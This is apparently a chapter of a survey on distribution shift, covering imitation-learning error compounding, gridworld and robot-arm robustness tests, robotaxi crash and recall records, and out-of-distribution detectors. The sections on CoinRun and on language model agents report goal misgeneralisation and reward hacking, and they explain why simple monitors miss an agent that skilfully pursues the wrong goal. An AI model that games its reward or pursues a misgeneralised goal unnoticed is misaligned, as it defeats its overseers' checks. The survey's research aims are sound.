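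On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, DOSER scored 93.2 on average, about the same as the best earlier method's 93.0, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. DOSER did better on two tasks in which a robotic hand handles a pen, scoring 83.6 against 72.7, but its scores there varied widely over only four training runs. A version of DOSER that penalised every unfamiliar action averaged 91.6 on the nine datasets, so sorting good unfamiliar actions from bad ones added less than two points.

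The sorting depends on predicting the outcomes of actions absent from the data, which is itself extrapolation. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also tested the agents in the same simulated worlds that had produced the data, so the results are evidence about unfamiliar actions in a familiar world. An agent that penalises such actions may still take a familiar action in a scene where that action does harm.

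### How one mistake leads to the next

An agent's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike those of a classifier labelling photographs. The problem is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, where a policy learns to predict an expert's action from recordings of what the expert observed and did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that people usually treat this as ordinary supervised learning, with training and test inputs from the same distribution, even though the learned policy influences its own test inputs.

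One test task was the racing game Super Tux Kart. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so recordings of good driving contain few views from the edge. A learner that steers slightly wrong moves nearer the edge, where it has seen fewer examples and is more likely to steer wrong again.

Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the learner's average error rate on the expert's own observations. The loss at each step is at most 1. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the learner's total loss would exceed the expert's by at most Tε. For the case where mistakes can also affect later steps, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound that grows with the square of T, usually written as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 instead of 0.1.

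The bound covers the worst case, in which the learner makes all of its mistakes on the expert's observations at the first step and never recovers. A 10% chance of a mistake at that step averages to 0.001 per step over the 100 steps, but if the learner makes that mistake, all 100 steps go wrong. The table compares this case with milder ones.

| When mistakes happen | What follows a mistake | Expected extra cost |
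|---|---|---|
| At any step | Nothing beyond that step | 0.1 |
| At any step | Recovery within 5 steps | At most 0.5 |
| Equally likely at every step | No recovery | About 4.9 |
| Only at the first step | No recovery | 10 |

Real tasks usually allow some recovery. But a test on held-out recordings of the expert would report the same accuracy, 99.9%, in every row.

Training the learner on states it reaches itself reduces the problem. Ross and Bagnell's version starts with the expert's policy and gradually replaces it with the learned one over several rounds of play. They proved stronger guarantees for it and got better results in the racing game and in Mario Bros. In a later method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert names the right action for each state the learner reached, and engineers add these examples to the training data and repeat. If the examples teach the learner to recover within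 a few steps, the gap between its performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This method needs an expert who can keep answering, and it covers only the states the learner reaches during training. Reinforcement learning agents that learn by acting already train on the states their own actions lead to, so they practice recovering from their usual mistakes. That practice may not help much once the environment has changed.

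### The moved lava

In one test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent learns to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava, and the researchers then shift the crossing one cell up or down. They trained Rainbow and A2C for a million steps each, with 20 runs per agent, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In the changed world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, where the best possible score is about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

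The test is harsh because the agents trained on only one map. A network could succeed there by learning a fixed route, without connecting the position of the lava to the direction of its next step. The paper notes that training on many lava maps would have made the test much less demanding. It also suggests two ways to handle the change without such training. The agent could sense the lava as it moves and steer around it, or it could keep as far as possible from the lava on the training map to leave room for error.

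Pretrained language models can recognise lava without having trained on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four of them the grid as text, without explaining the goal or the rewards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best, averaging −6.5. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each averaged about −34, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −54.7. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017 because the episodes were shorter, and all four models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

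GPT-5-mini's written reasoning in one episode shows that it correctly identified the lava tiles but wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the safe gap, so it moved up while still beneath a lava tile. In another episode, it went around the lava and reached the goal, so it evidently could do the task.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. All sizes learned to solve the lava task. In a different world, set on an island, training reinforced a misreading. The smaller models mistook the surrounding water tiles for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. They lost a point for each step, so walking into the water early scored better than wandering for a long time, and they learned to head for the water. Only one training run of the largest model reached near-maximal performance by going to the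 real goal.

### Robot arms under changed cameras, light and layout

Robot policies face the same problem with real or simulated camera images. A vision-language-action model takes in images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the can of soup", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on simulated table-top tasks, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the success rates of five, in per cent.

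| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Light | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 |

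RIPT-VLA's developers used reinforcement learning, but it was no more robust than OpenVLA-OFT.

A new camera position does more damage than new light because it changes where things appear in the image, according to *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026). A policy that has learned which movement goes with which place in the image will reach for the wrong spot when the camera shifts. The paper found that six models averaged only 58% success under camera changes, and that a policy's rank on unchanged tasks was a poor guide to its robustness.

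Wrist cameras help because they move with the hand. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view and kept the wrist view, three policies still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. *RoboLab* (2026) found a similar weakness in another simulator. The policies it tested often needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position, although they succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials under different lighting, even when the intensity changed 500-fold.

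Some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus were large, such as a camera twice as far away, so its averages do not show how the policies handle small ones. *M-WAM* (2026) tested a smaller change, raising the camera rig by 5 cm, which lowered the existing policies' scores by 39 to 57 percentage points. The paper's own model lost only 6.6 points, but the researchers had recalculated its camera calibration for the new position. A robot whose camera had been bumped would not have that correction unless it detected the bump.

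More varied training data helps considerably. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs with many such variations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) later reported 87.8% success across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, but new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remained unsolved.

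There is less evidence from physical robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained on several camera views was tested from a view it had not seen in training. It succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with headphones and a stand, which needs fine alignment. With the paper's method, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts at this task and closed a laptop lid, an easier task, in all 30 attempts.

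The scene can also change after the robot has started. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each of 8,000 simulated cases twice with the same initial actions, then changed something in one run, such as the position of the target. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. With the change, each policy failed in 21% to 56% of the cases it had solved without it. For eleven of the policies, moving the target reduced performance the most.

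Zhang and colleagues also tested three policies with the camera moved before the start and with it moved partway through. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Camera unchanged | Moved before the start | Moved partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

Moving the camera hardly affected HiMem-WAM, so sensitivity to camera position is not inevitable. X-VLA did better when it could make some progress before the view changed. Zhang and colleagues examined 106 cases that X-VLA solved when the camera stayed in place or moved partway through, but failed when the camera moved before the start. In 74 of these failures, the arm never came within 18 cm of the object.

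Infrequent images do not fully explain why the policies fail when the scene changes partway through a task. Many of them plan several movements from one image and carry them all out before processing the next, so they can miss a change at first. But when Zhang and colleagues varied how often four of the policies received a new image, success with a change stayed 11 to 23 points below success without one at every setting. In most cases the policies did receive an image of the changed scene, and many still failed.

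These benchmarks record whether a policy succeeds or fails, but not whether it gives any warning or whether some signal inside it could have been used to predict the failure.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The agents in the lava test lost their skill when the world changed, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

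The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin on the way. It had trained on a great variety of automatically generated levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. Going right and getting the coin had therefore earned exactly the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward to prefer one over the other.

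A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the path, so an agent that runs right will pick up many coins by accident. The standard agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimates, which come from a separate part of the network, the critic. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates would not have shown that the agent was running past its reward, because they would have risen as it approached the wall.

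The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. Comparing the critic with the policy would reveal a problem in this artificial level, but not in an ordinary level, where the wall stops the agent and the two agree.

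Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. Both changes are easy to make, but engineers have to realise beforehand that the coin's position matters.

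Sometimes training does not determine which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a failure depends on whether its designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and the rewards did not distinguish between those goals. Similarly, the pneumonia network's training labels did not indicate that it should ignore the hospital.

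### Lost skill and misdirected skill

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun agent's behaviour goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent no longer does anything sensible. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent was pursuing some goal and one in which it was following an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. They computed the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal for each of four policies in a small grid.

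| What the policy does | Probability that it was pursuing a goal |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 0.9999 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after its own starting point has moved | 0.07 |

The measure identifies the policy that has lost its skill, but it gives the policy that goes to the wrong place the same score as the two that succeed. It is also impractical outside small environments, because the calculation has to cover every goal the agent might have.

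Simpler monitors have the same weakness. A monitor for the CoinRun agent might raise an alarm at collisions, long pauses, nearly equal action probabilities or low value estimates. It could catch an agent that bumps into a wall for an entire episode, though the alarm might come too late for one that runs into the lava. But an agent that skips the coin moves as smoothly as it did in training. It only collects fewer coins, and in deployment there is often no software that counts them. A detector of unfamiliar scenes might flag a coin in an odd place, but it would do so whether or not the agent skipped the coin.

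Langosco and colleagues argue that skilled pursuit of the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only causes accidents. The argument is strongest for agents much more capable than theirs, which only missed a few coins. For a robot arm near people, accidents may be the greater worry.

Robot arms can fail in the misdirected way too. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction but left the objects in the scene, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, which suggests that it had learned to infer the task from the picture. An arm can pick up the wrong item without dropping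 or hitting anything, and a monitor that checks only its movements would record a normal run.

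## Robotaxis in situations their software misread

A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver. Its perception software, mostly learned from data, turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. Its planning software then predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path. Engineers write many of the planner's rules by hand, so a robotaxi is not a pure reinforcement learning agent like the one that ran past the coin. But robotaxis provide the best public record of machines acting on misread scenes, because companies in the United States must report crashes and safety defects to regulators, who publish many of the reports.

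Outsiders usually can't prove that a scene was out-of-distribution, because they would have to compare it with the company's private training data. But the reports often show whether the software missed a hazard or detected it and drove on. If the software detected the hazard and drove on, a missing rule or one given the wrong priority is a better explanation than unfamiliar input.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

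On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

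Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, with ample distance to stop. The table lists some of what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None | None |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Plan to steer around her |
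| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Slowing begins, alert sounds |

The software estimated an object's movement from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabelled Herzberg, it therefore treated her as stationary again, though she was walking steadily across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

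Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing hard braking. During that second, the car did not brake hard or warn the operator, who had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

A person walking beside a bicycle at night may well have been rare in the training data, which would help explain the changing labels. But Uber had also switched off the emergency braking built in by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Much simpler software could evidently recognise the danger, so most of the blame lies with Uber's rules for using what its sensors had detected.

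The changing labels were also a warning, which the software could have noticed without a new sensor or detector. If the software labels an object a vehicle, then a bicycle, then unknown, it should approach the object slowly.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the delay. When its engineers replayed the sensor data from Tempe, the new version braked about four seconds before impact. This shows only that the changes fixed the known case. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, before its cars had carried the public without an operator.

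### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran into her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

In its recall filing that November, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. It responded by pulling out of traffic, which is sensible after many minor collisions. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to examine the crash, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

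This case fits an OOD explanation better than the Tempe crash does. A pedestrian thrown from one car and trapped under another is extremely unusual, and the software misread both the collision and where she was. Still, the misreading could have done less harm if the car had been programmed to stay put after any collision until it could establish that nobody was underneath. It could have followed that rule without identifying the type of impact.

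The car alerted Cruise's remote staff that it had been in a collision, but the alert didn't help because the car moved without giving them time to act.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a crash. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The suspension prevented a repeat, but it also meant the corrected software was never really tested with the public.

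### Smoke, glare and floodwater

Fog, smoke and low sun can hide part of a scene from cameras, a form of covariate shift. On June 20, 2026, a Zoox robotaxi entered a smoke-covered fire scene, and the company issued a recall. The smoke may have kept the vehicle from recognising the scene, or the software may have detected the smoke but had no rule to stay out. Better training on smoky images would help in the first case but do little in the second, where engineers would have to decide how much smoke should stop a car.

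In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The system relies on cameras, and the inquiry concerns software that is supposed to detect when their view is poor. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a human driver to watch the road, so cars using it are not robotaxis.

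In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. This allegation is still under investigation. If it is right, these are silent failures in the full sense, because the check meant to catch bad input failed along with the driving software.

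Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had the opposite problem with floods. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, filed with NHTSA in May 2026, describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop. The software recognised the hazard but responded to it incorrectly, so an OOD explanation has little support.

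Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by April 20. Such limits keep cars away from likely floods without relying on each car to judge the water, but someone has to predict where the water will be.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's longest-running problem of 2026 was freeway construction. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and described the early events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later events led to another recall in November. A robotaxi recall normally means a software update and a public description of the defect, and the cars can stay in service.

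| Dates in 2026 | What Waymo cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Freeway limits until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New freeway limits, then a software update from June 16 to 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Another update on November 6 |
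| November 9 | Three entered closed lanes | A California freeway ban, then a halt on all US freeways |

According to Waymo's June filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. A recognition failure would fit an out-of-distribution explanation, although cones and closure signs are common. If a car recognised the zone but gave another hazard priority, the error was in planning, and more training images of cones would not correct it. The filing does not break down the incidents by fault.

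In its filing for the November recall, Waymo described cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). This description puts more emphasis on perception, but it doesn't explain why the cars made these errors.

There is little sign that the cars warned anyone in time. Wilkins describes a Waymo that accelerated through a construction zone in May with a couple aboard while police gave chase. In the June filing, Waymo left blank the entries for the cause and for any warning. This is weak evidence, because the form also covers faults such as worn brakes, where a noise might warn the driver. The June remedy is stronger evidence, because it gave remote staff more ability to help once a car was inside a construction zone.

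The remedy also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone. This helps a car that misses the first cone but recognises the next ten, though not one that never recognises the zone. Amodei and colleagues described this weakness in a robot that checks its route with the same visual system it uses to move.

Several cars often made the mistake on the same day, including five on April 19 and seven on May 18. Human drivers misread closures more or less independently, but cars running the same software can all misread the same closure, much as Google's classifier put a whole concert's worth of photos in one folder. The thirteen entries may therefore represent only a few distinct scenes, but each could affect every car that passes.

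The June update did not remove the defect, but it may have helped. The filing lists 13 entries over 38 days in April and May, and the November recall lists 11 incidents over 40 days. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period and its fleet grew over the summer, so the rate per mile may have fallen a good deal. Waymo has not given the number of freeway miles in either period, so the change is hard to measure. The November 6 update did not remove the defect either, since three more entries followed within three days.

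*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's DMV attributed its November 11 order to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. On November 9, three Waymo cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, where workers could have been in the road. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and that it was working with officials to resume freeway service.

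The order applied only to California, but Waymo soon stopped using freeways everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in the state. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and that staying off freeways was the only remedy so far.

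Banning robotaxis from freeways keeps them out of closed freeway lanes better than either patch, because a car that never joins a freeway cannot misread a closure there. The spring restrictions worked the same way, but problems followed when Waymo lifted them because of improvements that turned out to be incomplete. A ban also doesn't fix the underlying defect, so the cars could still misread similar closures on ordinary streets.

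### Police directions

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. Rivers reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

A driver who has never seen a traffic break can usually work out what to do. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first one and staying behind the police. He argues that driving is a social activity, full of waves, glances and improvised arrangements, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

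A traffic break is a good candidate for an OOD scene because it is rare and the road looks open beyond the patrol cars. But the public accounts describe only what the car did, and it may have recognised the police and still treated them as slow traffic. A rule against overtaking police cars that are moving across several lanes with their lights flashing would cover this case. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes that improvement for cars that have detected a possible construction zone, so it may not have applied here.

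Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view.

The car evidently recognized the signal at first, which suggests that its software lacked a rule for how long an instruction lasts. Uber's software similarly discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. In both cases, the software stopped using useful information while the situation was still dangerous.

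The rule is hard to write because a car that discards an officer's instruction immediately may drive into cross traffic, while one that waits indefinitely will block the intersection after the officer has left. Waymo finished its software update on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall, but there is still too little public evidence to judge the result. Hogan points out that an officer might also direct a robotaxi onto a highway it is not allowed to use. Engineers would have to decide in advance whether the instruction overrides the restriction.

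### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus with its stop arm out while students were getting off. The agency said similar incidents had highly likely happened before, given how many miles the cars drove.

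Waymo described the defect that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could drive on before the lights went out or the arm folded back. In the same passage, the company mentioned features designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles.

This looks more like a planning fault than a failure to recognise an unfamiliar scene. School buses are common, and a car that stops for one has recognised at least part of the situation. A feature that moves the car out of another vehicle's way could well override the decision to stop. The software may also have stopped detecting the lights or misread them partway through the stop, in which case a rule to wait until they go out would not have been enough.

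People outside the cars noticed the errors. The federal inquiry began with video of the Atlanta incident, and in Austin the school district documented the violations. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin and whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district had requested. A pause at those times would have protected children whether or not the software recognised a bus, but riders would have had no Waymo robotaxis for part of the day.

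Waymo chose a software update and told NHTSA that all affected cars had it by November 17, 2025, but more violations followed. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, along with others involving the district's buses. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a previous recall had fixed the problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

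Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped. If a fleet illegally passed four buses a month for three months before an update and two a month for eight months afterwards, 16 of the 28 incidents would come after the update even though it had halved the rate. The real fleet was also growing, and schools and police were presumably watching more closely once the problem was in the news, both of which could have raised the later count.

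Waymo responds that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the query. One would expect this if later changes had solved the problem, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and an authority to act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped bus would be far better evidence. Waymo could estimate it from its own recordings, provided that its software or staff can find the encounters the cars misread.

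### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In late 2025, it put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth the human rate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If these figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymos on the same roads would prevent many injuries, and keeping Waymos off the road altogether would lead to more.

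Critics object that the company makes the comparisons itself and that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. A careful, sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The choice of standard matters more when judging whether robotaxis are as safe as a machine should be than when judging whether they improve on existing traffic.

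Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has long argued that robotaxis have driven too few miles to support conclusions about deaths. The arithmetic supports this for the early years. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and Waymo did not pass 100 million driverless miles until July 2025. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 27% chance of driving that far without a death. The evidence is improving, as Waymo was adding about two million miles a week by October 2025, but it is still much stronger for injuries than for deaths.

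The average also does not show what happens in particular situations. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. One crash hardly changes a rate calculated over more than 100 million miles. The crash also does not show that the software misread anything, since a child can run into the road too late for any driver to stop.

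Most of the mistakes in Waymo's recalls do not appear in crash statistics. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the November filing, so they did not affect its crash rate. Whether a car in a closed lane hits someone depends largely on where the workers are standing. With enough repetitions, the harm would eventually show up in the crash rate, but the cars gave no warning of their mistakes, and regulators who waited for the crash rate to rise would act only after workers had been injured.

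## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to classifiers

When software gives no warning, its operators learn of mistakes from complaints, police reports or injuries. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to warn them before anyone acts on the software's answer. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors for classifiers. The best ones catch nearly all unfamiliar inputs of some kinds but miss most inputs of other kinds.

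### From a score to an alarm

Engineers set a detector's threshold by computing its scores for normal inputs that they kept out of training. If they have 1,000 of these inputs and can tolerate false alarms on 5%, they choose the threshold at which the detector flags the 50 it scores as most unusual.

This procedure doesn't use unfamiliar inputs, so engineers don't know beforehand what share of them the detector will catch. They do know the false alarm rate, provided that normal inputs stay the same.

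The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = the largest of p_1, …, p_C

A low value counts as strange. The energy score uses the logits without turning them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_C))

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 and an energy of −2.41. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but their energy is −7.41. Energy can therefore detect when all the logits are unusually low, as often happens when an object activates few of the network's features.

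The Mahalanobis distance uses the features directly:

D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the input's list of final features and μ_c is the average of those features over the training examples of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly vary. Take two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a distance of (2/2)² = 1, which is ordinary. An input 2 units away along the second has a distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, which is very strange.

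Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of a classifier's confidences to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For a vision transformer classifying CIFAR-10 images, about 82% of confidences were rounded this way. The rounding lowered the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones to 0.859, from 0.949 with 64-bit arithmetic. Some published comparisons may therefore understate how well confidence detects errors.

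### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence and energy reflect how well the known labels fit, and the Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the features are. An unfamiliar object can look normal by either standard if its features overlap with those of a known class.

Detectors can also mistake normal inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label fits and low confidence is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with the new objects in ImageNet-OOD, scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

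They also tested 14 ImageNet models on three collections of unfamiliar images, at the usual 95% setting. Plain confidence let through an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, and energy and two similar scores each let through more than 60% on average. Textures were easier to detect than most, but even the best model let through 48% of them with confidence as the score.

Li and colleagues gave sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At least 95% of the pairs passed as normal. This is less worrying than it looks, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data. The difference is therefore covariate shift, and there is no reason to reject a pair that the model classifies correctly.

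Adding the Mahalanobis distance to confidence, after putting both on a common scale, helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on photographs of plants and animals.

These arguments rule out a guarantee that the scores will detect unfamiliar inputs. The scores can still be evidence of unfamiliarity without measuring it directly, as a fever is evidence of infection. The strength of that evidence depends on which unfamiliar inputs the classifier receives.

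Few researchers have replied to Li and colleagues directly, and nobody seems to have published a rebuttal. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, considers that the two papers' findings support each other. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class identified it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to normal data did as well, but the gap varied a lot. For memos in a collection of scanned documents, the AUROC was 0.985 with labels and 0.937 with the best detector. For posts from one online newsgroup, it was 0.882 with labels and at most 0.60 without.

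Balachandran also found that a faulty benchmark can make a working detector appear to fail. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on the memos, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, but they were in both the network's training data and the detector's normal data. After Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.911.

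### Ensembles

An ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, appeals as a detector because it can separate two kinds of doubt. Suppose two networks both give "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%. The picture is probably ambiguous. If one network gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the matter. The usual formula splits the uncertainty in this way:

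entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. When two networks both give each of two classes a 50% probability, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it due to ambiguity. The entropy is also 1 bit when each network is certain of a different class, but then it is all due to disagreement between the networks.

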